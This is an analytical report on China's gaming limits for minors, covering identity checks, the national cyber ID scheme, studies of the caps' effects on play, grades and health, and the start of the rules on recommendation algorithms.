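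Figures like these show that few accounts belong to known minors, but not that few minors play. When a child switches from their own account to a parent's, the company's figure for minors falls as if the child had stopped playing, unless a check on who is playing detects the switch. Tencent makes more of these checks than most companies, so its 0.7% is more reliable than a figure based on registrations alone. Still, the drop in its figure doesn't show that children's gaming fell by the same amount.

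### What the checks cost

The burden of real-name checks falls mostly on adults, who accounted for more than nine-tenths of playing time on Tencent's games before the 2021 limits. A company cannot exempt adults from the limits without first identifying them, so every adult player gives up anonymity to let the company restrict a small minority.

Each new check also requires more sensitive data. A record check needs a name and a number, an owner check needs a face, and the 2026 system may also take a voice sample. Unlike a password, a face or voice can't be changed after a leak. China has begun to regulate the use of such data more closely. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) reports that the CAC issued detailed rules requiring organisations to file information about the facial-recognition systems they use.

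Player checks also mistake adults for minors. Companies have not published error rates, but even a good system would have this problem. Suppose children play 1% of the sessions on adults' accounts, and the software flags 90% of those sessions but also 2% of the sessions that adults play. In 100,000 sessions, it would flag 900 played by children and 1,980 played by adults, so adults would account for more than two-thirds of the flagged sessions. Most of these adults could clear themselves with a face scan, but they would have to give the company more facial data. Those who refused could end up under a child's limits.

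Some companies have turned to cruder rules. NetEase's party game Eggy Party restricts registrations by elderly users, since many accounts in a grandparent's name really belong to a child. This may well block a lot of evasion, but it also makes it harder for older people to play. Kingnet's ban on minors goes further, denying them even the hours the law allows. In 2022, the institute that tested the 20 games questioned outright bans, using a Chinese idiom about giving up food for fear of choking.

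### The national network identity scheme

The government now offers another way to verify identity online, which doesn't require users to give their details to each company. The Ministry of Public Security released a pilot app in 2023 and published draft rules with the CAC in July 2024. The draft drew more than 17,000 comments, according to China Media Project. Six departments issued the final measures in May 2025, and they took effect on 15 July.

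A user registers once with the state platform, using an official ID, and receives an online number and a digital certificate linked to it. When a game or other service needs to verify the user, the platform confirms their identity. Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* explains that the service should not then ask for more personal details in readable form. The September 2026 draft rules on minors refer to this state ID service.

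Supporters say the scheme improves privacy. The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* points out that private companies previously had to verify users themselves. Central verification could let thousands of them hold less personal data. Caixin Global's *New Rules Issued for Online Identity Verification* (2025) says the measures limit data collection, require explicit consent and promise equal service to people who do not take part.

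Critics of the internet ID scheme are more worried about the state than about companies. Chinese Human Rights Defenders and ARTICLE 19's *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) argued that the scheme would restrict expression and access to information and make human rights defenders' work harder. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, acknowledged that China already required real names online, but said the new ID would erode what anonymity remained. In Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China’s New Internet Law Raises Privacy Fears for 1 Billion Users* (2025), a Public Security Ministry official defends the service as a secure and convenient way for citizens to verify their identity.

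Supporters and critics of China's national cyber ID are partly talking about different risks. *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025) contrasts the promise that companies will collect less data with the fear that the government will gain more control over people's lives online. Both could happen. A family worried about a careless game developer would benefit, while a dissident would have more to fear from a single government platform that verifies users for many services.

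A central database is also an attractive target for hackers. Biometric Update's *China releases draft case for national digital ID* reports that in 2022 hackers stole a huge collection of personal data that the Shanghai police had left exposed online. Caixin Global adds that the app relies on third-party plug-ins, which could increase the risk of leaks.

How voluntary the scheme will remain is also uncertain. Experts cited by Caixin Global warn that people may find it hard to refuse once most services use it. Nationality For All reports that a trial began in 81 apps in August 2024, and that critical posts disappeared from Chinese platforms during the consultation.

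For gaming, the scheme mainly improves record-keeping and checks on who owns an account. It does little to show who is playing, because a parent can verify an account with a state-issued number and then hand the phone to a child.

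## Whether the caps reduced playing time

Surveys of children mostly show less gaming after the 2021 cap. The largest collection of playing logs shows no fall in playing time after either that cap or the 2019 quota, but the logs cover players of every age, so they conflict with the surveys less than they seem to.

### Logged play at all ages

Zendle and colleagues obtained their logs from Unity Technologies, whose software many studios use to build games. Unity also offers studios a service that records how long each player profile spends in a game each day. The researchers used anonymous records from mainland China for the 11 weeks on either side of 1 November 2019, when the 90-minute quota began. The records cover 7.04 billion hours of play and about 2.4 billion profiles. They stop in mid-January 2020, before the pandemic could distort them.

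In an average week before the quota, 0.77% of profiles played heavily, meaning more than four hours a day on six days. Afterwards 0.88% did, a rise in the odds by a factor of 1.14. The researchers had decided before downloading the data that only a factor of two would matter in practice, so they report no meaningful change and do not claim that the quota backfired. Average playing time also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week.

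An increase of this size is ordinary, and heavy play rose by more in Belgium, Poland, Russia and Sweden over the same weeks. The researchers found no significant change in heavy play or average playing time when they compared Chinese profiles with profiles from elsewhere in East Asia. They also looked for a surge in new accounts, which might have meant that children were starting again under false details, but installations fell slightly after the quota began.

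A second analysis followed 10,000 individual profiles and found that their odds of heavy play were 1.25 times higher under the quota. But the sample includes only profiles that played in all 22 weeks, so it leaves out any child who gave up a game because of the quota.

At reviewers' request, the researchers repeated the main comparison for the stricter cap of September 2021. Heavy play rose from 0.44% to 0.59% of profiles, and average play rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week. Chinese schools reopen at the start of September, which should have reduced children's play even without a new rule. Play rose anyway, which suggests that these logs mostly record adults' play.

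The logs contain no ages, so the researchers could not check this. The best guide to the share of minors is Tencent's figure for its own games, 6.4% of playing time in September 2020. Suppose the share in Unity's data was the same and the quota halved minors' play:

- Total playing time would fall by 3.2%.
- The average in the data actually rose by about 7%.
- If adults had played 11% more, the average would still have risen by 7%, despite the halving.

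Even if every minor had stopped playing, the loss in playing time would have been smaller than the rise the researchers observed. Nobody could tell that case from the total alone apart from one in which the quota did nothing and everyone played 7% more.

The same problem affects the test for heavy play. If minors made up 6.4% of the profiles that played heavily and all of them stopped, the rate of heavy play would drop from 0.77% to 0.72%. That is an odds ratio of about 0.94, far from the researchers' threshold of a factor of two, so even a quota that ended all heavy play by minors would have failed this test. Its effect would also have been hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, since the odds of heavy play in single weeks before and after the rule differed by as much as 68%.

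Tencent's 6.4% is only a rough guide to minors' share of play, because it dates from ten months after the quota began and excludes children who play on adults' accounts. If the share were 15%, halving minors' play would cut the total by 7.5%, which would be easier to detect but could still be masked by a rise in adults' play.

The data have two other limits as evidence about children. They contain more profiles than China has people, so many players must have several, and someone who spends an hour in each of five games may be counted as five light players. The games also come mainly from small developers. If children left Tencent's games for those of small developers with weaker checks, the play recorded in Unity's logs would rise even if children's total play fell. Zendle and colleagues raise this possibility but advise caution because the increase was so small.

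The researchers accept that a fall in play among children could be hidden by a rise among adults, but they still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their data are strong evidence against the quota having reduced heavy play across this part of the market, but show little about minors.

### Students just under and just over 18

Wang's data include people's ages, which Unity's logs lack. The data come from the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey that Peking University runs every two years. Wang used the 2020 and 2022 surveys to compare people aged 16 and 17, whom the 2021 cap covers, with people aged 18 and 19, who are exempt. This method, called difference-in-differences, estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, assuming both would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

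The averages for high-school students show where the result comes from.

| High-school students | 2020 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18: minutes online a day | 256 | 237 | −19 |
| 18 or 19: minutes online a day | 272 | 328 | +56 |
| Under 18: play games daily | 23% | 19% | −4 points |
| 18 or 19: play games daily | 25% | 26% | +1 point |

The two changes in time online differ by about 75 minutes. Wang's preferred model works in percentages and adjusts for sex, household registration and parents' education. The estimated effect in that model is 56 minutes a day, about a fifth of the 2020 average of 259 minutes. In the full sample, which includes people who were not in high school, the effect is 42 minutes.

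Three-quarters of the raw difference comes from older students spending more time online, and only a quarter from minors spending less. Counting the older students' increase is reasonable, since minors might well have gone online more too if there had been no cap. But this means the 56-minute fall in internet use is relative to a forecast of what minors would have done without the cap, while their own reported time fell by about 19 minutes.

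Wang also estimates that the share of high-school students who played at all fell by 10 to 11 percentage points relative to older students. In the raw data, the share rose from 59% to 60% among minors and from 57% to 63% among older students, a gap of five points. The estimate is larger because the mix of respondents changed. Between 2020 and 2022, boys went from 45% to 53% of the minors and from 57% to 50% of the older students. Boys are much more likely to play, so adjusting for sex widens the gap. After the adjustments, the share who played fell by about two points among minors and rose by eight or nine among older students.

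The gaming results are weaker than the internet results. In the full sample, neither measure of gaming changed significantly. Among high-school students, the fall of eight to nine points in daily gaming is significant only at the 10% level. When Wang corrected for testing six outcomes at once, neither gaming result was significant even at that level. Wang argues that the correction is unnecessary because gaming was what the policy directly targeted. That is reasonable, but the evidence that gaming fell is still not very strong.

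The estimated fall in internet time is also surprisingly large. Wang calculates that a typical high-school student played 1.23 hours a day before the 2021 cap and would play 0.43 hours under full compliance, a cut of 48 minutes. The estimate exceeds that, although many students plainly did not comply. Almost a fifth of the minors still played every day in 2022, when the law allowed online games on only three days in a normal week, though some of them may have been playing offline games. Students may also have spent less time on videos and chats about games, which would add to the fall. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 90 minutes, so the true effect could be well below 48 minutes.

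Wang's method may understate the effect. At boarding schools, 18-year-olds cut their daily gaming relative to 19-year-olds, although the cap applied to neither. Wang suggests that they were following their younger classmates. If so, the cap also changed the comparison group's behaviour, and the true effect is larger than the estimate. But this evidence relies on only 75 boarders aged 19 in 2020 and 64 in 2022. The estimated fall among 17-year-old boarders is 26 percentage points, but only 18% of that sample had played daily before the cap, so at least part of the estimate must come from 19-year-olds playing more.

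These figures come from a draft of the study. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2026, Wang also reports sharp falls in gaming and internet use, but replaces the draft's "high compliance" with "substantial but incomplete compliance". The new wording fits much better with the students who still played every day.

### The pandemic and the tutoring crackdown

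Both of Wang's surveys took place during the pandemic, when school closures and lockdowns changed how much time students spent online. Comparing minors with older students removes only the effects that were the same for both groups, and Wang warns that the pandemic may have exaggerated the response to the caps. The survey has no data on online games from before 2020, so nobody can check whether gaming among minors and older students had been changing at the same rate.

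The "Double Reduction" policy, introduced in 2021, the same year as the gaming cap, limited homework and private tutoring. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, found that private tutoring increased, as did the time parents spent helping with schoolwork. Children may therefore have had less time to play for reasons unrelated to the cap. If the policy had instead given them more free time, as planned, the cap would have looked less effective than it was.

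The tutoring rules probably affected students aged 17 and 18 at the same kind of school in much the same way, so Wang's comparison of the two ages should remove most of the rules' effect. Surveys that only compare children before and after the cap can't separate the cap's effect from that of the tutoring rules.

### What children report

Zhou, Liao and their colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences carried out one of these surveys in December 2021, three months after the cap began. Teachers in the researchers' networks told 2,846 pupils about an online questionnaire. The resulting paper, *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (2024), covers the 430 who said they had played online for at least two hours a day before the cap, with an average of about three and a half hours.

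The researchers reported that 84.7% of this group complied with the cap. They asked pupils what they did when they wanted to play but couldn't, and counted as compliant everyone who did not admit to using a relative's identity (14%) or renting an account (3%). A pupil who had found another way to play would therefore count as compliant. For example, 23% said they played other games that had no limits, and the researchers did not treat this as a violation.

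Pupils who admitted breaking the rule had played more before the cap, averaging about 265 minutes a day, compared with about 201 for the rest. Among rural pupils, 21% admitted breaking it, compared with 11% in towns and cities.

Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, criticised this study for ignoring the 2019 quota. That quota had already limited online play to 90 minutes on ordinary days, so Xiao argued that children who played for two hours or more were breaking the rules, and called them "counterplayers". This goes slightly too far, because a child who split two hours between two companies' games might not have exceeded either company's limit. But Xiao's point makes the compliance figure harder to believe, because most of these children had been getting past a looser limit, yet nearly all of them said they were not evading a much stricter one.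 Either the 2021 checks were far more effective than the earlier ones or some of the answers were untrue.

In their reply, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) widened the analysis to all 2,715 children in the survey, whose average age was just under 11. They found that 93.6% complied and that average playing time fell from 60.1 to 43.5 minutes a day, a drop of 28%.

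The average of 43.5 minutes a day is about five hours a week, but the cap allows three. If every compliant child had used the full three hours, the other 6.4% would have had to play for five hours a day to produce that average. The researchers suggest that children may have included offline and single-player games, which the cap does not cover. That could account for the difference, but it would also mean that the survey did not measure online play alone. Alternatively, many children whom the researchers counted as compliant may have played online for more than three hours a week.

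The timing of the survey may also have exaggerated the fall. Pupils recalled in December how much they had played before September, and many were probably thinking of the summer holidays. For *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy on problematic use*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 546 students, aged 16 on average, in the summer holidays, during term and in the winter holidays. Time online and problematic internet use fell once term began, then rose partway back in the winter holidays. That rise is hard to attribute to the cap, which is relaxed on public holidays but not for the rest of the school holidays. Chen and colleagues conclude that holidays and growing older may explain some of the change, and that stable routines might help more than limits on gaming.

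Yang and colleagues surveyed the same 459 rural adolescents in September 2021, March 2022 and September 2022. Weekly gaming fell from 3.52 to 2.63 hours among the 151 whose first score on a smartphone addiction test was high, and from 2.71 to 2.36 hours among the other 308. The researchers attribute these declines to the policies.

The study's first questionnaire went out in September 2021, after the cap had begun, so the study has no measurement from before the cap. It also had no comparison group. Many things other than the cap might have changed how much the participants played, including being a year older by the end.

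The larger fall in the high-scoring group is also what one would expect from regression to the mean. A test score partly reflects how someone happens to feel that day. People chosen because they scored high will include many who were having an unusually bad day, and on average they will score closer to normal the next time, whatever the government does. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions, the expected distance from the average at the second test is

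later distance = *r* × first distance

In September 2021 the two groups were 21.5 points apart on the smartphone test. A year later the gap was 8.9 points, because the high scorers dropped from 41.4 to 29.6 while the others rose slightly, from 20.0 to 20.7. If scores a year apart had a correlation of about 0.41, regression to the mean alone could produce all of this narrowing.

Regression to the mean cannot explain the whole change, because it moves high and low scorers towards the average without changing the average itself. Across all 459 participants, average gaming time fell by 32 minutes a week, from about 2.98 hours to 2.45. These adolescents probably did play a little less by September 2022, or at least said they did, but the study cannot show that the cap was the reason.

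### The industry's figures

The most confident statement about the cap came from the game industry. In November 2022, the research firm Gamma Data and a government-run industry body affiliated with the games regulator reported that minors' gaming addiction had been "basically resolved" (The China Project, 2022). Their main evidence was that more than 75% of young players now spent less than three hours a week on games.

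According to industry figures that Wang cites, 67.76% of minors were already playing for less than three hours a week in 2021, and this share rose only modestly, to 75.49%, in 2022. The share playing for longer fell by about a quarter, from 32% to 25%, which would be a respectable result for a public health measure if the cap caused it. But one minor in four was still playing for longer than the law allows in a normal week.

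Niko Partners' survey of the same year gave a similar figure, 29%. The two surveys differ mainly in how their publishers presented the results.

Neither survey measured addiction, which does not depend on hours alone. The industry body counted the children who stayed within the time limit, but described the result as if it showed how many were not addicted.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the 2019 quota required little change from most children. According to official survey data that Wang uses, a typical high-school student under the quota played for about 52 minutes on a weekday and 102 minutes on a weekend day. The quota allowed 90 minutes on both, so even perfect enforcement would have changed the average only slightly. The main analysis by Zendle and colleagues covers this quota, while the surveys cover the stricter 2021 cap, which is far below what a typical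 student played.

The studies also count different things, because some use logs of account activity and others use surveys in which people report their own behaviour. Fortune (2021) describes an account, registered to a 60-year-old, that achieved a rare feat of skill at 3 a.m. on a Monday. The account had passed 17 face checks that year, yet Tencent could not establish whether its owner had been playing. If a child had been playing, the company's logs would still show the play as an adult's. A survey could attribute it to the child only if the child answered honestly.

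Self-reports of screen time are often inaccurate. Wang cites a review of earlier research in which people's estimates had a correlation of only 0.38 with records from their devices. Random mistakes would make Wang's results less precise without biasing them, but a change in minors' honesty would bias them. Minors had a reason to be less honest after September 2021, because a 16-year-old who admitted to playing on a Tuesday was admitting to getting round the rules. Wang acknowledges that if minors under-reported more after the cap, the estimated effect would be too large. Their reported time online fell by only 19 minutes, so fairly modest under-reporting could account for the whole fall.

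In a separate study of mobile app data, which does not depend on children's memories, Wang found that the use of gaming apps fell significantly after September 2021, while people spent more time on social media and e-books. This supports the surveys and suggests that the fall in gaming was not just a change in what children were willing to admit.

The app data and the Unity logs can both be accurate. Large companies have the strictest checks, so a fall in children's play should be clearest in their games. Unity's data come mostly from small developers, whose checks are weaker, and some children may have switched to their games. No study has followed the same children from one kind of game to the other, so the extent of any switching is unknown.

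### Average players and the heaviest players

The evidence points to a real but modest fall in gaming after 2021 among children who play a moderate amount. Zhou and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and both of Wang's studies all found less gaming, using methods with different weaknesses. In the two surveys that measured time, reported play fell by five minutes a day among rural adolescents and 17 minutes among younger children. Neither survey had a comparison group, so these figures are better treated as a rough range for what children report than as the effect of the cap. There is no good evidence that the 2019 quota either raised or lowered minors' playing time.

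Much less is known about the heaviest players, whom the officials and parents behind the caps worried about most. Zendle and colleagues measured heavy play but could not tell who was a child. Wang knew who was a child, but the national survey asked only whether students played and whether they played every day. The high-scoring group in the study by Yang and colleagues averaged three and a half hours of gaming a week, well short of heavy play, which means more than 24 hours a week.

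Ordinary surveys include too few heavy players to fill this gap. Fewer than 1% of the profiles in Unity's data played heavily in a given week. At the same rate, a survey of 2,715 children would contain about 21 heavy players, and Wang's 407 high-school minors in 2022 would include about three. Because profiles don't correspond exactly to people, the real numbers could be much higher, but probably not high enough to measure a change reliably.

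The little evidence on heavy players is mixed. The pupils in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study had averaged three and a half hours a day before the cap, and three-quarters said they felt restricted by it. Some very likely cut down. But the more they had played before the cap, the more likely they were to borrow or rent someone else's identity, so the cap may have worked least well on the children who played the most.

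Game companies could settle much of this question because they hold both playing records and verified ages. Zendle and colleagues report that, as of 2023, the companies had not given independent researchers access to the records. They call for a system that would link the records to players' ages and survey answers while protecting players' privacy. That system would still need a way to identify children using adults' accounts.

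## Effects on other screen use, study, health and earnings

Chinese officials limited children's gaming to give them more time for sleep, study and sport. So it matters what children did with the time they no longer spent on games, and whether their schoolwork or health improved.

### Where the time went

Displacement is the movement of users or time from a restricted service to an unrestricted one, as when children swap games for other apps. Wang looked for it in a data company's estimates of daily downloads and revenue in Apple's Chinese App Store. Wang began with the 1,500 highest-earning apps on 1 August 2021, a month before the cap, and kept the 791 that stayed active for a year on either side. About half were games. Wang then compared revenue before and after the cap, using data from May 2021 to March 2022.

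| Type of app | Comparison group | Estimated change in revenue | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games rated 4+ | All non-game apps | +9% | No |
| Games rated 9+ | All non-game apps | −12% | Yes |
| Games rated 12+ | All non-game apps | −3% | No |
| Games rated 17+ | All non-game apps | +8% | Borderline |
| Books | Non-recreational apps | +23% | Yes |
| Social media | Non-recreational apps | +11% | No |
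| Entertainment | Non-recreational apps | +9% | No |
| Education | Non-recreational apps | −17% | Yes |

The ratings describe a game's content, not the age of its players, but Wang argues that games rated 9+ attract the most minors. Downloads did not follow the same pattern as revenue, perhaps because children mostly played games they had already installed.

The data don't include users' ages or the time they spent. Wang uses revenue as a stand-in for the number of active users, which works only if average spending per user stays the same. The 12% fall is also surprisingly large. Minors alone could have caused it only if they had provided at least 12% of these games' revenue, but players under 16 provided only 2.6% of Tencent's receipts from games in China. Perhaps minors had been spending a lot through adults' accounts, or some adults stopped playing when their younger friends did. The comparison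 group may also exaggerate the fall, because it includes the book and social media apps that may have gained from the cap.

Wang reports that game revenue fell on weekdays, when minors could not play, but fell less or even rose at weekends. Book and social media apps gained on weekdays and returned towards normal at weekends. This pattern points to the cap as the cause, because a general change in adults' tastes would be unlikely to follow the legal timetable so closely.

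The 17% fall for education apps probably has a cause other than the gaming cap, since the 2021 limits on private tutoring would have hurt these apps anyway. Wang's week-by-week analysis also shows their revenue as roughly flat, so the fall is weak evidence that children studied less.

Surveys give clearer evidence of a shift to short video. Of the 430 frequent players whom Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 59% said they watched short videos when they couldn't play, 51% watched anime or television series and 36% played sport. Pupils could choose several answers. Girls and pupils without a regular hobby were more likely to choose short videos. The paper also reports that 41% studied, but its figure of 117 pupils for this answer is 27% of the group.

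Many of these pupils would have watched videos anyway, and the researchers did not ask whether they now watched more. However, the industry report of November 2022 found that use of short-video and streaming apps had increased, according to The China Project. Among the things minors said they did with the time saved from gaming, studying ranked fifth and outdoor events seventh, behind social media, texting friends and watching Douyin. The state-run Global Times called it worrying that much of the time once spent on games now went to short videos.

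The national survey seems to contradict this. High-school students' time online fell by 56 minutes a day relative to students too old for the cap. Wang found no clear change in short-video watching. The share who watched every day rose by about two percentage points relative to the older students, with a margin of error of 13 points.

Both findings can be true if students replaced only part of their gaming time with short video. For example, a student who gave up 50 minutes of gaming and watched 20 more minutes of short video would spend 30 minutes less online. If the student already watched every day, the national survey would not show the extra viewing, because it records only whether and how often students watch short videos.

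The pupils Zhou and colleagues surveyed also had a history of heavy play and were younger, under 13 on average compared with 16 or 17 in Wang's study. The most plausible reading is that children moved some of their gaming time to video, but no study has measured how much.

### Study and grades

There is no clear sign that students used the time to study. Wang estimates that minors' weekday study time rose by 2% relative to older students, but the true change could be anything from a 6% fall to an 11% rise. An 11% rise would add more than an hour to the roughly ten hours they already studied on a weekday, so the survey doesn't rule out that they spent all of the lost internet time on schoolwork.

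The results for grades are just as imprecise. Students rated their own rank in class on a five-point scale, and minors' average fell by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations relative to older students. The margin of error was 0.27 either way, so the study could have missed a worthwhile improvement. Rank is also a poor measure of progress, since it cannot rise for everyone in a class at once. In the published abstract, Wang reports no "detectable short-run improvements in academic performance".

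Exam marks are a better measure, and Wang obtained them for 19,203 final-year students at 31 high schools in Binzhou, a city in Shandong province. The students sat a mock college entrance exam on 17 January 2022, the 139th day of the new cap. Most were close to 18, so their dates of birth determined how long the cap had applied to them.

| Student's 18th birthday | Days under the cap | Days free of it |
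|---|---|---|
| Before 1 September 2021 | 0 | 139 |
| 1 November 2021 | 61 | 78 |
| After the exam | 139 | 0 |

Among students who were still 17 on exam day, being a month older made no difference to exposure, because the cap had applied to all of them throughout. Among those who had turned 18 during the term, each extra day of age meant one more day of unrestricted gaming. If unrestricted gaming harms marks, a line showing marks by age should bend downwards at 18. It should not drop suddenly, because someone who turned 18 the day before the exam had had only one free day. This method is a regression-kink design, and the quantity it estimates is

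kink = slope just above 18 − slope just below 18

In a simple version of the test, marks fell by 0.161 standard deviations per year of age below 18 and by 0.444 above it, a change in slope of −0.283. The term lasted 0.38 of a year, so a student free of the cap all term would score about 0.11 standard deviations lower than one under it all term. This would be evidence in the cap's favour. The estimate for Bincheng, the county with the best internet coverage, was twice as large.

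But the result depends heavily on how Wang ran the test. When Wang used a standard procedure to choose whom to compare, only students within about ten weeks of turning 18 were kept. The estimated kink was then −0.21 with a standard error of 0.375, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Wang fitted curves instead of straight lines, the estimates ranged from −2.9 to +0.6. Wang concludes in the published abstract that there are "no robust effects on exam outcomes".

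The Binzhou test also covers only what happened when the cap ended for students a few months away from a major exam. Many of them may have had little time for games anyway. The test cannot show whether a ten-year-old who grows up under the cap will do better at school.

### Health and well-being

The evidence on physical health is thin. Minors' self-rated health worsened by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to that of older students, just short of statistical significance. Minors' average hardly changed, from 3.95 to 3.94 on a five-point scale, while older students' rose from 3.68 to 3.87. Wang warns that the pandemic may have distorted the first ratings, from 2020.

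Minors may have slept slightly less. The study's model estimates a fall of about 4%, or 20 minutes a night, though the draft misreports this as about three minutes. The raw averages support the larger figure, since minors slept 15 minutes less in 2022 than in 2020, while older students slept two minutes more. The result was no longer significant once Wang corrected for testing many outcomes, so it does not establish that the cap reduced sleep. Still, nothing suggests that minors went to bed earlier because they had stopped playing.

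There are also signs that minors' mental well-being declined. Their happiness and life satisfaction fell by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation relative to older students. Their scores on a short depression questionnaire rose by about half a point on a scale from 8 to 32, though the rise was not statistically significant. Wang suggests that losing a favourite pastime may have left some of them bored, frustrated or stressed, which is plausible because many popular games are played with friends. But the pandemic may have contributed, and the published abstract describes this evidence only as "suggestive".

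A study of younger pupils had more favourable results. *The impact of the world's first regulatory, multi-setting intervention on sedentary behaviour* followed 7,054 pupils aged nine to 18 from before to after the 2021 changes. Their sedentary time fell by 46 minutes a day, according to the science magazine Cosmos. But the study evaluates the gaming limits together with limits on homework and tutoring, which are also sedentary, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from the gaming limits. It also compares the pupils only with themselves before the changes.

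If children replace games with short videos, they may not benefit. *Not all screens are equal*, an analysis of nationally representative data on Chinese children and adolescents, found no significant link between online gaming and physical activity, but watching short videos was associated with too little activity, especially among girls and primary school pupils. This is a correlation, and inactive children may simply watch more videos. Still, it suggests that a rule that moves children from games to video feeds is unlikely to make them fitter.

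### Grades and pay at university

The strongest evidence that heavy app use does harm comes from university students. In *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence*, Barwick, Chen and colleagues (2025) linked phone records to grades and first salaries at a mid-ranking university in southern China. They had phone and university records for 6,430 students who enrolled between 2018 and 2020. The average student spent 93 hours a month on phone apps, including 12 on games.

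Students who use their phones a lot may get poor grades for other reasons, such as stress. Barwick told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the researchers therefore needed outside events to show more than a correlation. The first of the two they used was China's 2019 gaming quota for minors. Only 8% of the students were young enough to be covered, but the students had an average of four friends from before university who were under 18. When the quota began, students with more of these friends cut their own gaming more. This is indirect evidence that the quota reduced some minors' play, although the researchers did not observe the friends' gaming.

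The second event was the September 2020 release of Genshin Impact, a very popular game that increased app use most among students who were already heavy users before university. The researchers estimated the effect of apps on grades from the changes in app use that these two events predicted.

The university also assigned roommates at random, so students had not chosen each other for a shared love of games. This let Barwick and colleagues measure how app use spread between roommates. When roommates' app use rose by one standard deviation, a student's own use rose by 5.8%.

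The table gives the effects of an increase of one standard deviation, which is 108.5 hours a month, or about three and a half hours a day.

| Outcome | Student's own app use rises | Roommates' app use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Grades in required courses (0–100 scale) | −0.72 points | −0.45 points |
| Physical education grade (0–100 scale) | −2.7 points | No clear direct effect |
| Starting pay | −2.3% | −1% |

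The fall in grades is 36% of a standard deviation among students of the same subject and year, though it is small in points on a 100-point scale. Roommates matter partly because students copy them and partly because someone playing games in a shared bedroom makes it hard to study.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers' model relates grades and pay to the logarithm of hours, but they convert the results as if the logarithm rose in proportion to hours. An increase from the average of 93 hours to 201 raises the logarithm by 0.77, not the 1.17 they use. With the corrected figure, a student's grades would still fall by about 0.47 points and starting pay by about 1.5%.

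Location data show part of how the harm happens. After Genshin Impact came out, the average student arrived at the study halls 18 minutes later and returned to the dormitory 23 minutes earlier. The minors' quota had the opposite effect on students with under-age friends, who arrived about 17 minutes earlier and left about 20 minutes later. Heavy users were more likely than others to say that games are addictive. Barwick and colleagues take this as a sign of poor self-control rather than ignorance, which would mean that some of the use was compulsive.

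The evidence on sleep is weaker. The researchers found that heavy phone use at night was associated with about 30 minutes less sleep, but they inferred when students fell asleep from when they stopped using their phones, so the two were bound to be linked. *Associations between different types of screen-based sedentary behavior and sleep*, which uses the same national survey as Wang, found that gaming and watching short videos were associated with slightly lower rates of insufficient sleep in some groups of school-age children. This may be because children with more free time both play and sleep more.

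Barwick and colleagues then estimated what would happen if China extended the three-hour weekly cap to university students. They limited each student to 12 hours of phone games a month, which would affect about a third of the monthly records and reduce average gaming from 12.1 to 8.0 hours. Because students copy their roommates, each hour cut leads to a further 0.078 hours, and so on. The total reduction is

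4.1 ÷ (1 − 0.078) = 4.45 hours

The cap would cut average gaming time by 37%, to 7.65 hours. In the researchers' model, when a student and their roommates all game 1% less, the student's starting pay rises by 0.025%. The cap would therefore raise starting pay by about 0.9%, or about 48 yuan a month on the average salary of 5,377 yuan.

The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It assumes that every student obeys the limit and that nobody switches to a computer or another app. The researchers find that social media does about as much harm as games, so a student who replaced an hour of gaming with an hour of social media might gain nothing. The simulated limit is a monthly total that students could use whenever they liked, while the limit for minors is a fixed hour. The salaries are first salaries from a single university, and the estimated effect of roommates' gaming on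 pay is significant only at the 10% level.

### Harmful apps and a cap without visible gains

Barwick and colleagues find that app use lowers university students' grades, while Wang finds that a cap on gaming has no detectable effect on schoolchildren's grades. These results are compatible because Barwick and colleagues estimate what happens when a student uses apps less, whereas Wang estimates what happens when a law restricts one kind of app. The law can improve grades only to the extent that it reduces total app use.

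That improvement would be too small for Wang's data to reveal. If apps harmed high-school students' grades as much as they harm university students', the estimated cut of about a fifth in their time online would raise grades by

0.613 × ln(259 ÷ 203) ≈ 0.15 points

Here 0.613 is Barwick and colleagues' estimate of the effect on grades, and 259 and 203 are the minutes spent online per day without and with the cap. The gain is about 0.08 standard deviations. Wang's margin of error for class rank is more than three times as large, and the Binzhou test is no more sensitive when it uses the standard procedure. The two studies are therefore compatible, and Wang's results do not prove that gaming is harmless or that the cap had no academic benefit.

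The effect on schoolchildren could also be smaller than the calculation assumes. University students decide for themselves whether to go to class, and those in the study by Barwick and colleagues missed 9% of the required classes in their main subject. High-school students have teachers and parents who make sure they attend, so even one who plays a lot in the evening will usually be in class the next morning.

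## Rules on recommendation algorithms

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, regulate the product itself, whereas a cap on gaming hours limits the player without changing the game. The provisions apply to adults as well as minors and set no limit on hours. The 40-minute limit in Douyin's youth mode is a separate measure.

### What the provisions require

Article 8, the central rule, bars providers from setting up models that violate law or ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption" (DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). It also requires them to check their models, data and results regularly. The provisions do not define addiction. The Chinese word, *chenmi*, also appears in the gaming rules and is an everyday term for being hooked on something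 rather than a diagnosis.

Under Article 17, providers must offer users either recommendations that ignore their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off, and must stop at once when a user switches it off. They must also let users choose or delete the tags, such as "football" or "new parent", used to personalise their feeds. Article 16 requires providers to publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms.

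Under Article 18, providers have to develop versions suited to minors and may not use recommendations to lead them into online addiction.

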